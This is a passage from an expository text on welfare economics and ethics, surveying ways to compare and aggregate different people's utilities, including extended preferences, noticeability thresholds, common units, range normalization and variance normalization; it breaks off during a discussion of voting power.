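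Carol can coherently want to be Alice while knowing that she is Carol, just as a patient can prefer being cured while knowing that she will stay ill. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, compare such a preference with a belief about oneself. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realize that he is doing it himself. His belief that someone is making a mess differs from the belief "I am making a mess", which would lead him to straighten the sack in his own cart. Carol's preference is similarly about which person to be, not about an impossible world in which Carol and Alice are identical.

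Deciding whose extended preferences to use is harder. Harsanyi and Arrow argued that everyone's extended preferences would be the same. If two people's preferences differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their upbringing. Harsanyi proposed including all these causes in the description of the lives being compared, so that nothing would be left to make two judges disagree.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that imagining a different upbringing doesn't free anyone from the effects of the one they had. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he now values adding to knowledge. He knows he would care less about it if he were a financial adviser, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

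Broome illustrates the mistake with someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If she has c units of comfort and e units of excitement at age t, her utility is

U = (t/100)·log c + (1 − t/100)·log e.

With 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, U is 1.25 at age 25 and 1.5 at age 50 (using base-10 logarithms), but multiplying U by 100/t reverses the order, giving 5 at age 25 and 3 at age 50. At any one age, this only changes the unit, so the new function represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement. So even if we know how age shapes her preferences, we can't tell whether she is better off at 25 or at 50. Similarly, knowing how Alice's and Bob's characters shape their preferences isn't enough to tell which of them is better off.

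Harsanyi and Arrow seem to have relied on a second argument. If Carol had all of Alice's characteristics, nothing of Carol would remain, so Alice's life would be exactly as good for Carol as it is for Alice. The same is true for any other judge, so judges who always preferred the better life would agree. Broome accepts this but doubts that, for any two lives, one must be objectively better than the other. Two rational and well-informed people can weigh knowledge against luxury differently without either being wrong.

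If the judges disagree, we have to combine their rankings, which raises a problem much like Arrow's. Greaves and Lederman describe a further difficulty that arises even with a single judge. In their example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Laurence could prefer being Makena eating fish to being Makena eating meat, even though Makena herself would choose the meat. They argue that a theory of welfare based on extended preferences must either override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons between people undecided, or let preferences and welfare depend on each other with no independent starting point.

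### The smallest noticeable difference

In 1956 Luce pointed out that people can't taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. Someone with a sweet tooth is indifferent between no grains and one, between one and two, and so on, but still prefers a spoonful to none. Luce represented such preferences with a utility function u and a threshold δ, where the person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than δ. Because u comes from choices without risk, it need not be a positive affine transformation of the person's utility function for gambles.

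The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that we count every just noticeable increase in pleasure equally, no matter whose it is. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from an axiom they call Consistency, which says that if two allocations of goods differ only in what one person gets, society prefers one exactly when that person does. Society therefore ignores any difference that she can't notice. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society's preferences also have a utility function and a threshold, δ₀.

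Imagine improving Alice's share little by little and leaving Bob's alone. Alice begins to prefer her new share when her gain passes her threshold, δ_A. By Consistency, society begins to prefer it at the same moment, which is when society's gain passes δ₀. One noticeable step for Alice is therefore worth δ₀ to society, whatever Bob has, and so is one noticeable step for Bob. If we compare allocations that are a whole number of steps apart for each person, society's utility is

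u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ_A)·u_A + (δ₀/δ_B)·u_B, where c is a constant.

Alice's weight is inversely proportional to her threshold. Tripling her utilities also triples her threshold, so her contribution stays the same. If her threshold is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.5, a gain of 1 for Alice is 10 steps and a gain of 2 for Bob is 4 steps, so society prefers Alice's gain. This weighting follows mainly from the requirement that society ignore unnoticeable differences. Without it, society could give each of Alice's steps double weight, or use a formula that isn't a sum.

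The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived a similar rule in 1975 from a different axiom. He required society to prefer an option if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody has the opposite preference. With two people, society should therefore move a cent from Alice to Bob whenever she wouldn't notice the loss and he would notice the gain. Argenziano and Gilboa think such a transfer feels deceptive. The Consistency axiom doesn't require it, because that axiom applies only when one person's goods change.

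Counting noticeable steps gives plausible answers in some cases. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the car park and the door, while another driver hardly notices them. An extra $100 improves a poor person's life by more noticeable steps than a rich person's. But the rule also gives a fine wine to a connoisseur rather than a layperson, because the connoisseur notices many more steps between an ordinary wine and a fine one.

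Argenziano and Gilboa suggest this seems unfair because the layperson could learn to appreciate fine wine if he had the chance to drink it. If we count steps over several years, it may be worth giving him some now so both people can appreciate it later. This reply doesn't apply to a layperson who will never learn. It also doesn't answer the more basic objection that a person can reliably choose the better of two wines without caring much which one she gets.

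The weights may also depend on the convention for what counts as noticeable. Psychologists usually call a difference noticeable if a person detects it 75% of the time. Requiring 90% would raise everyone's threshold, but perhaps not in the same proportion. If Alice's threshold doubled and Bob's tripled, her weight relative to his would increase by half.

### A change that counts the same for everyone

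Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we seem to have no "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, set out to find one. The simplest candidate is money. Suppose each person's utility is the value of the garden to them in dollars, plus the number of dollars they have:

u = v(garden) + m.

Giving everyone t more dollars raises everyone's utility by t, whatever is planted in the garden. If Alice values roses $30 more than vegetables and Bob values vegetables $20 more than roses, planting roses gives the higher total utility. Dollars can serve as a common unit because we can describe a payment without mentioning anyone's preferences.

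Caradonna and Raines replace the payment with any family of changes to the social state that add up as payments do. A change of size 0 does nothing, and a change of size s followed by one of size t has the same effect as a single change of size s + t. If φₜ(x) is the state that results from applying a change of size t to state x, people's utilities are comparable when every person's utility function satisfies

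u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. When utilities are comparable in this sense, they prove that a planner who uses only comparisons of gains, and who satisfies conditions like Arrow's, must rank states by the sum of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers had reached a similar result by assuming that gains are comparable, whereas here the family of changes supplies the comparison.

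A common unit doesn't always exist. Any change of positive size has to benefit everyone, and no change can benefit two people with exactly opposite preferences. If roses, vegetables and gambles between them were the only options, Alice and Bob would have no common unit.

When people face the same gambles, we can get a common unit by counting a particular change in the gamble as an equal gain for everyone, but different changes can give different units. Suppose Alice and Bob will both receive the same prize, which could be $0, $50 or $100. Alice's utilities for these prizes are 0, 8 and 10, and Bob's are 0, 4 and 10. Moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to $50 raises Alice's expected utility by 0.08 and Bob's by 0.04, whatever the original gamble was. To make these gains equal, we divide Alice's utilities by 8 and Bob's by 4. Adding the results gives a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's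 theorem, whose weights depend on which prizes we move probability between. If we move it from the worst prize to the best, we divide each person's utilities by their range, and the result is relative utilitarianism.

Another kind of change multiplies the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor, and reduces the chance of the worst prize to compensate. If the factor is eᵗ, everyone's expected gain over the worst prize is multiplied by eᵗ, so the logarithm of that gain rises by t. We therefore add the logarithms of people's gains. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this ranks options the same way as the Nash product with the worst prize as the fallback.

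The table compares $50 for certain with a 58% chance of $100 and a 42% chance of nothing. (Strictly, the theory covers only gambles that give every prize some chance, but adding tiny chances of the other prizes wouldn't affect the rankings.)

| Change that defines the unit | $50 for certain | 58% chance of $100 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move probability from $0 to $50 | 8/8 + 4/4 = 2 | 5.8/8 + 5.8/4 = 2.18 | Gamble |
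| Move probability from $50 to $100 | 8/2 + 4/6 = 4.67 | 5.8/2 + 5.8/6 = 3.87 | $50 |
| Move probability from $0 to $100 | 8/10 + 4/10 = 1.2 | 5.8/10 + 5.8/10 = 1.16 | $50 |
| Multiply every chance except that of $0 | ln 8 + ln 4 = 3.47 | ln 5.8 + ln 5.8 = 3.52 | Gamble |

Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group of people is varied enough, the only common units come from these two kinds of change and mixtures of them. With three prizes, a group of three people with different attitudes to risk is varied enough. Suppose a third person has utilities 0, 6 and 10, the averages of Alice's and Bob's. If we halve Alice's and Bob's numbers, the third person's utility for any gamble is the sum of theirs.

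1. As we apply a change that defines a common unit, the rate at which each person's expected utility v rises can depend only on that person's current v. Otherwise we couldn't renumber v so that it rose at a constant rate.
2. The third person's rate must also equal the sum of Alice's and Bob's rates for every combination of their utilities. This is possible only if each person's rate has the form av + b, with the same a for everyone but possibly different values of b.
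3. If a is 0, each person's v rises steadily, which gives a weighted sum. If every b is 0, everyone's v grows by the same percentage, which gives the Nash product. If a and every b are positive, we get a Nash product with a fallback below the worst prize.

This partly answers the complaint that Harsanyi had no reason to add up these particular utilities instead of, say, their squares. For such a group, suitably weighted expected utilities share a common unit, and so do the logarithms of gains, but the squares of the utilities don't.

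Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as measured in one unit, not that this measures how anyone feels. Every row of the table passes their test, and they leave the choice among units to further economic or moral reasons. We can describe moving probability from $0 to $50 without mentioning preferences, but we still have to decide whether to count it as an equal gain for Alice and Bob. If Bob is poor and Alice is rich, $50 may matter far more to him.

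Their test can also reject a familiar unit. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income it would need, at some fixed prices, to be as well off as it is now. In an example with three households and two goods, Caradonna and Raines show that these dollar figures have no common unit, even though the same prices apply to everyone. To collect a given amount of tax, adding the dollar figures favours raising the price of the second good. Adding utilities measured in a common unit, based on increasing everything the households consume by the same percentage, favours raising the price of the first.

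### Multiplying instead of adding

In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms propose multiplying people's utilities so that we don't need an exchange rate. Browning and Veit explain in their review of the book, *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* (2021), that the rule applies to episodes of pleasure, with time in place of probability. An episode that spends a third of its time at one intensity and two thirds at another corresponds to a gamble with those chances. As with years of life, comparing an episode with no episode at all fixes the zero of each person's pleasure but leaves the unit arbitrary.

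If we rank options by the product of people's utilities, changing one person's unit doesn't change the ranking, but moving that person's zero can reverse it, as with geometric means of ratings. So the rule avoids the need for a common unit only if we have found each person's real zero.

It still involves a comparison between people. Doubling Alice's pleasure exactly makes up for halving Bob's, whether her pleasure is ecstasy or mild contentment. Someone who thinks the size of the gain matters, not just its proportion, has no reason to accept this.

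The rule can also rank pain above pleasure. If Alice is at −2 and Bob is at −3, the product is 6, which is higher than the product of 5 when Alice is at 1 and Bob is at 5. We could treat pain separately and minimize the product of people's amounts of pain, but Narens and Skyrms see no obvious way to combine a group's pleasure with its pain.

Comparing groups with different members brings back the problem of units. If Alice and Bob have pleasures of 2 and 3, their product is 6. Adding a third person with a pleasure of 0.5 reduces the product to 3. But if we measure her pleasure in units a tenth as large, her pleasure is 5, and adding her raises the product to 30.

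Multiplying utilities causes a different problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Alice and Bob can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. The product is 16 for the certain option and 9 for either outcome of the toss. If we multiply first and then average, the certain option ranks higher, although Alice and Bob both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5. If we average first and then multiply, the toss ranks higher, by 25 to 16, although either outcome has a lower product than the certain option. According to Browning and Veit, Narens and Skyrms accept that we must give up either coherent choice or respect for unanimous preferences, or else go back to adding utilities.

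Narens and Skyrms suggest that people who want to add their utilities agree on an exchange rate through discussion. On their view, no rate is truer than another, so comparisons between people express how we want to treat each other. Browning and Veit doubt this. They think there could be facts about whose pleasure is more intense, because people have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, although they admit that neuroscience may never be able to measure these differences in intensity.

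### Weights from preferences alone

In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) derive an exchange rate between people's utilities using only their preferences over gambles. They start with the Pareto frontier, the options and gambles for which no alternative makes one person better off without making someone else worse off. They rescale each person's utilities so that their worst point on the frontier is 0 and their best is 1, and then average across people. An option's inefficiency is how far its average falls below the highest available average.

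Suppose Alice and Bob can also plant herbs, which are worth 0.7 to Alice and 1.2 to Bob on their original scales. Neither of them prefers bare ground to any other option, so it isn't on the frontier. Alice's utilities on the frontier run from 0 to 1 and Bob's from 0 to 2.

| | Alice, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | Average | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbs | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Roses | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
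| Vegetables | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Bare ground | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 1.4 |

Gonczarowski and Segev prove that this is the only measure that satisfies six axioms, apart from the choice of one unit for all situations:

- An option is less inefficient than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.
- The inefficiency of a gamble is the average inefficiency of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
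- Some option or gamble in every situation has an inefficiency of zero.
- Removing options doesn't change the differences in inefficiency between the others, provided that each person's best option and worst point on the frontier stay equally good for them.
- It doesn't matter who is who.
- Duplicating the whole situation, people included, doesn't change the differences in inefficiency.

The first three axioms imply that inefficiency is the shortfall in some weighted sum of utilities. The fourth makes each person's weight depend on the gap between their best and worst points on the frontier, and the fifth makes these gaps count equally. The sixth makes the measure an average, so we can compare groups of different sizes.

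Ratios of inefficiency are therefore meaningful, even between different situations. In the table, bare ground is about nine times as inefficient as roses. Gonczarowski and Segev use such ratios to study a common way of allocating objects, in which people take turns choosing in a random order. They consider all methods that ask people only for a ranking and give them no reason to lie. None of these methods has a worst-case inefficiency more than 28% lower than that of random turns.

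Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities over all the options, so adding an option that everyone dislikes can change its ranking of the others. Arrow called a rule with this defect "extremely unsatisfactory". Rescaling over only the Pareto frontier avoids the problem, and we no longer have to decide whether to include outcomes such as everyone's death.

The fifth axiom is hard to accept as a claim about welfare. If Alice only cares about flowers and Bob will go hungry without vegetables, the gap between best and worst still counts as 1 for each of them. Each person's range also depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a greenhouse worth 2 to Alice and −4 to Bob. It is on the frontier because it is Alice's favourite, and it widens her range to 2 and Bob's to 6. Roses and vegetables used to tie, but now roses average 0.58 and vegetables 0.5, even though neither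 person has changed their mind about them.

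## What happens when everyone's utilities are given the same range?

Range normalization gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst options. It replaces each person's utility function u with

(u − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are that person's lowest and highest utilities among the options. The worst option then has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these numbers.

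The formula gives the fraction of the way from worst to best that we used to build utilities. This fraction is the same on every scale, so the formula removes both free choices. If Alice and Bob each have a rescaled utility of 0.6 for an option, each number is a fact about that person alone. The rule adds the assumption that the two numbers count equally.

If someone is indifferent among all the options, max equals min and the formula divides by zero. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give such a person utility 0 for every option. The philosopher Ted Lockhart, who proposed a similar rule for moral theories, treated every option as maximally right in this case. Either choice adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But anyone with even a slight preference gets the full range. Utilities of 0 and 0.001 become 0 and 1,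 just as utilities of 0 and 1,000 do. A rule that uses only preferences over gambles can't treat these two pairs differently, because they represent the same preferences.

### Adding an option can change the winner

Suppose two people value options x, y and z at 10, 9 and 0, and a third person values them at 0, 5 and 10. If only x and y are available, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other option gets 0, so x wins by 2 to 1. If z is also available, y wins with a total of 2.3, against 2 for x and 1 for z.

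| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first two people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third person | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |

Nobody's preference between x and y has changed. Adding z shrinks the utility gap between x and y from 1 to 0.1 for each of the first two people, but only to 0.5 for the third.

With two options, range normalization is the same as majority voting, so its choices between pairs can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. If we offer two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that any rule that equalizes a statistic of the utilities separately for each menu can produce such cycles.

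We can prevent both problems by rescaling over a fixed list of possible options, whether or not they are available. The ranking of x and y then stays the same when z becomes available, but it depends on how people feel about z even when nobody can choose it.

### Relaxing Arrow's conditions

Rescaling over a fixed list of possible options violates Arrow's independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, quote an argument for giving up the condition: we can't say that Alice prefers roses to vegetables more strongly than Bob prefers vegetables to roses unless we know how each of them compares roses and vegetables with other things.

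Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the social ranking respond to the intensity of people's preferences, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker conditions. They replace independence with a requirement that the planner ignore changes in preferences about redundant options. An option is redundant if some gamble among the other options is just as good for everyone, so society could achieve the same expected utilities without it.

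They also require anonymity, a technical form of continuity, and a weak condition that the social ranking respond positively to people's preferences. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others shared her preferences.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They consider the exchange rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst against another person's chance of the same. Their four axioms fix this rate at one for one:

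1. The planner obeys the expected-utility axioms and the strong Pareto principle. By Harsanyi's theorem, she maximizes a weighted sum of the rescaled utilities, but the weights could still depend on everyone's preferences.
2. The exchange rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences (separability). It follows that each person's weight depends only on her own preferences, so the planner can't give someone extra weight because her tastes are unusual.
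3. Suppose Alice ranks b between a and c, and everyone else is indifferent among all three. If b moves up or down within that interval for Alice, the exchange rates stay the same (invariance). A series of such moves can turn any preferences into any others, so Alice's weight can't depend on her preferences at all. The planner therefore can't give her less weight for having bad taste.
4. It doesn't matter who is who (anonymity), so all the weights are equal.

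The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. It also assumes that nobody is indifferent among all the options and that no two people have identical preferences. Börgers and Choo show that a planner whose choices satisfy the axioms is a relative utilitarian, but they don't claim that a planner should satisfy them.

Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by adding to Harsanyi's axioms an impartiality condition for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Caradonna and Raines derive it by counting a given shift of probability from the worst prize to the best as an equal gain for everyone.

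### The menu or all possible options?

Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also assumed, without listing it as an axiom, that removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the others. Without this assumption, independence only requires the planner to ignore preferences about options that aren't on the menu, and rescaling everyone's utilities over the menu meets that requirement. Each of their two theorems keeps either independence or the unlisted assumption and weakens the other just enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. In both theorems, the planner obeys the expected-utility axioms, the strong Pareto principle and anonymity.

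The weaker conditions use comparable options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person likes it exactly as much as some gamble among them. The gamble can be different for each person, so a comparable option need not be redundant. It only has to lie within everyone's existing range. In our example, z isn't comparable to x and y, because two people like it less than either and the third likes it more than both.

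| Where utilities run from 0 to 1 | What the planner must still ignore | What can now affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Over the menu | All preferences about unavailable options | Adding or removing an option that isn't comparable to the rest of the menu |
| Over all possible options | Which options are on the menu | Preferences about unavailable options, if they change someone's best or worst |

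To see why the weights must be equal, suppose we add one option for each person that she considers as good as her current best and everyone else considers as bad as their current worst. These options don't change anyone's range, so they can't affect the ranking of the original options. Swapping two people's preferences has the same effect as swapping the labels on their two added options, so the planner must be indifferent between those options. The weighted total for each added option is the weight of the person who likes it, so the weights are equal. The full theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or ten for three people.

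Rescaling over the menu can give terrible answers. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five young children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the menu, x wins by 4 to 1 because four children prefer it. If we also count possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead, y wins, because the extra toy becomes a tiny part of each of the four children's ranges, while the fifth child's life is still nearly all of hers.

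A defender of the menu version can reply that fairness may depend on which options are available. Someone might leave the last apple in a bowl for others but take an apple if there are two. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, where people shouldn't gain from alternatives that the others would never accept. For public policy they recommend counting all possible options, partly because governments often decide on one proposal at a time and need those decisions to be consistent.

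They apply the second version to a company that sells to students and adults. If it can charge different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. If it can't, everyone pays $30. Each group's consumer surplus is the most its members would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. The possible prices run from the production cost, here zero, to prices at which nobody buys. At a price of zero, the surplus would be $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults.

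| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total | Students, rescaled | Adults, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Adding up gains in dollars favours a single price over separate prices for students and adults. If there are as many students as adults, relative utilitarianism favours separate prices, because students lose a larger share of their possible gain under a single price. If fewer than about 29% of customers are students, it favours a single price too.

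### Is this the only way to compare preferences?

Many people defend range normalization as fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman claimed in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), without relying on fairness, that it is the only correct way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied. He applied it to each person's ranking of everything she has thought of, not just the options on a menu.

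A summary that Hausman has called accurate gives two arguments. First, suppose Ira and Jill each get the outcome at the bottom of their own ranking. Neither has any preferences satisfied, so anyone who says Jill is worse off must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction. Second, suppose Jill's preferences change until they match Ira's, while she remains at the bottom. Her preferences are no better or worse satisfied than before, but she is now as badly off as Ira, so she must have been as badly off as him all along. The same reasoning applies when both are at the top of their rankings.

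Hausman didn't recommend using the rule. He thought its results were so implausible that we should stop identifying welfare with preference satisfaction. For example, a person who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off than someone with the same life and less imagination, because her actual life is further from the top of her scale. A commenter on the summary objects that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human's. (This assumes that bacteria have preferences.)

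Weintraub (1996), in a critical note on Hausman's article, argues that he fails to show that the rule is unique. She adds that if we rejected every theory of welfare that doesn't allow acceptable comparisons between people, we would have to reject other plausible theories too. Even if Hausman is right about how well preferences are satisfied, we need a further premise before we can add the results. Ira and Jill could both have all their preferences satisfied, yet satisfying one person's preferences could matter more than satisfying the other's.

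Amartya Sen had questioned the argument from fairness in 1970. He pointed out that we could set the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1, instead of setting the utility of their best option to 1. This also treats everyone by the same formula, and it can produce a different winner. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing an evening out.

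| | Concert | Play | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total with Sen's rule | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Bob's preferences are exactly the reverse of Alice's, so we would expect them to cancel out. They do with equal ranges, but Sen's rule favours Bob. Alice likes two of the options, so she has to divide her total of 1 between them, while Bob can give nearly all of his to the play. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects Sen's rule for this reason. Sen's broader point survives, since other rules, such as equalizing the variance, also make opposite preferences cancel. (A geometric argument for equal variance gives equal ranges instead if we measure distance differently.)

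### Extreme, unlimited and dishonest preferences

The range depends on only two options, and nobody may want to choose either of them. Suppose we add an option w to x, y and z. The first two people value w at −90 and the third values it at 5. The first two people's rescaled utilities for x, y and z are now 1, 0.99 and 0.9, so the totals are 2, 2.48 and 2.8, and z wins. The three menus have produced three different winners, although everyone's preferences stayed the same.

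We could leave w out by considering only the Pareto frontier, as Gonczarowski and Segev do. Option w isn't on the frontier because y is better for two people and just as good for the third. But z is on the frontier, so this restriction doesn't prevent the earlier switch from x to y. Rescaling over all possible options prevents both changes, if we can agree on what is possible. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could adjust the context to suit each case could justify almost any choice.

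Some people have no best or worst option. If Alice's utility for n years of life is n, no finite range covers all the lives she might have. If Bob's is n/(n + 1), his utilities never reach 1, but we can still use 1 as the top of his range. Peitler and Schlag do this for menus without a best option, but they exclude people who have no best or worst among all possible options. Hausman thought that unbounded utilities could not be compared between people.

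We could still rescale over a menu that stops at some number of years, but the result depends on where it stops. If the menu runs from 0 to 100 years, going from one year to two counts as 0.01 for Alice and about 0.17 for Bob. If it runs to 1,000 years, the gain is still about 0.17 for Bob but only 0.001 for Alice. As the menu grows, Alice loses nearly all her influence over whether anyone gets that second year.

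People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. When the options are x, y and z, y wins by 2.3 to 2. If one of the two people who prefer x claims to dislike y as much as z, the total for y falls to 1.4 and x wins. The rule limits exaggeration, because multiplying all her utilities by 1,000 would have no effect. If utilities were summed without rescaling, it would let her dictate the outcome. We could try to infer utilities from people's choices instead of asking for them, but that helps only if they didn't expect the planner to use those choices.

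### Sophie's case

Range normalization can give one moral theory far too much influence, even when no preferences are misreported. A theory's choice-worthiness function measures how strong the reasons for each option are according to that theory. Someone who is unsure which theory is true might rescale each function to run from 0 to 1, weight it by her confidence in the theory, and choose the option with the highest total.

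*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tests this on Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. On the utilitarian theory, nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

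On the absolutist theory, lying is as bad as anything can be, so it loses the full range of 1, or 0.01 after weighting. Suppose Sophie has four relatives and each life saved is worth one happy life. On the utilitarian theory, lying then gains 4 units out of a range of 20 billion, or about 0.0000000002 after weighting. The loss is about 50 million times the gain, so Sophie should tell the murderer the truth. The loss would still be larger if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only one in a hundred million.

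This happens because the absolutist theory puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its range, while almost everything Sophie could do makes only a tiny difference within the utilitarian theory's range. A defender could reply that most people who condemn lying think some acts are much worse. If the absolutist theory ranked lying far above mass murder, the difference between lying and not lying would take up only a small part of its range. But that replaces Sophie's theory with a different one, and she may have some confidence in the original.

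We could also rescale only over Sophie's available options, as Lockhart proposed. With just two options, each theory gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01. But suppose Sophie could also open a dam and drown a million people, which she would never consider. Both theories reject this option, but adding it stretches the utilitarian range so far that her family's lives count for only 4 millionths of it. Telling the truth then wins by about 0.01.

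## What happens when everyone's utilities are given the same variance?

In variance normalization, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which gives everyone's utilities a variance of 1, and then choose the option with the highest total. This method uses all of a person's utilities, whereas range normalization uses only the highest and lowest.

To calculate a standard deviation, we first have to state which options are on the list and how much weight each one gets. If option i has utility uᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the mean m and variance s² are

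m = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ

s² = w₁(u₁ − m)² + … + wₙ(uₙ − m)²

The rescaled utility of option i is its standard score, (uᵢ − m)/s, which is the same on every utility scale. Subtracting m is optional, because it shifts every option's score by the same amount. As with equal ranges, someone who is indifferent among all the options doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing among six options, each with a weight of 1/6. Alice's utilities are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Bob's are 3, 7, 3, 7, 0 and 10.

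1. Alice's mean is 0.5, and each of her utilities is 0.5 away from it. Her variance is 0.25 and her standard deviation is 0.5.
2. Bob's mean is 5, and his utilities differ from it by −2, 2, −2, 2, −5 and 5. The squares of these differences add up to 66, so his variance is 66/6 = 11 and his standard deviation is about 3.32.
3. We divide each person's differences from the mean by that person's standard deviation and add the results.

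| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice's standard score | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bob's standard score | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 | −1.51 | 1.51 |
| Total with equal variances | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.51 | 0.51 |

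With equal ranges, A and C tie for first. With equal variances, F wins.

Going from A to F, Alice loses 1 unit and Bob gains 7, so F beats A if one of Alice's units is worth less than 7 of Bob's. Equal ranges make her unit worth 10 of his, while equal variances make it worth 3.32/0.5, or about 6.6. Alice's utilities are at the ends of her range, half at each end, so her standard deviation is half her range, the largest it can be. Bob's is only a third of his range because four of his utilities are closer to the middle. Equalizing the standard deviations therefore gives Bob a wider range than Alice.

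### Equal distance from indifference

Quantities other than the variance could be equalized. Sen's rule equalizes the gap between each person's mean and worst utilities, as long as everyone judges the same number of options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested equalizing the gap between the mean and the best, as another alternative to equal ranges. When Alice and Bob had opposite preferences about an evening out, Sen's rule favoured Bob, but Sepielli's would favour Alice. Sen and Sepielli both concluded that the choice of equal ranges was arbitrary.

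In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord reply that we can choose among these rules by asking which one gives everyone an equal say. They make "equal say" precise in two ways.

Their first argument starts from the fact that someone who is indifferent among all the options has no say. As we multiply Alice's utilities by 0.1, then by 0.01 and so on, they get closer to equal and she has less influence on the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a person's say by the distance between her utilities and the nearest set of equal utilities.

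We can treat Bob's six utilities as the coordinates of a point in six-dimensional space. The points with six equal coordinates form a straight line. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance from Bob's point to the point where every coordinate is c is

√((u₁ − c)² + … + (uₙ − c)²).

This distance is smallest when c is the mean. The smallest distance is √66, or about 8.12, for Bob and √1.5, or about 1.22, for Alice. To make the two equal, we have to count one of Alice's units as about 6.6 of Bob's, as we did when we equalized the variances.

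The paper's proof gives this distance as the standard deviation, but it is √n times the standard deviation, because the standard deviation divides the sum of squares by n before taking the root. The conclusion is still correct, since √n is the same for everyone judging the same n options.

Measuring distance differently leads to a different rule. If distance is the largest absolute difference on any single option, the nearest set of equal utilities gives every option the utility halfway between the person's highest and lowest. The distance is half her range, so equal say means equal ranges. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences on all the options, the nearest set gives every option her median utility, and the distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median.

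Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the Euclidean distance is the only one of its family that treats all directions in the space alike, but they don't think this is enough reason to choose it. All three distances treat the options alike, because none of them changes when we swap two options' labels. The Euclidean distance also stays the same when we rotate the space, but a rotation mixes the utilities of different options, and it is hard to see why fairness between people should depend on that. So the argument rules out Sen's and Sepielli's rules but leaves many others.

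### Equal voting power

The second argument uses an idea from voting theory. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election when we know nothing about how other people will vote. To apply this to utilities, suppose we know nothing about a group's preferences and then add Bob's utilities to the group's with a very small weight p.

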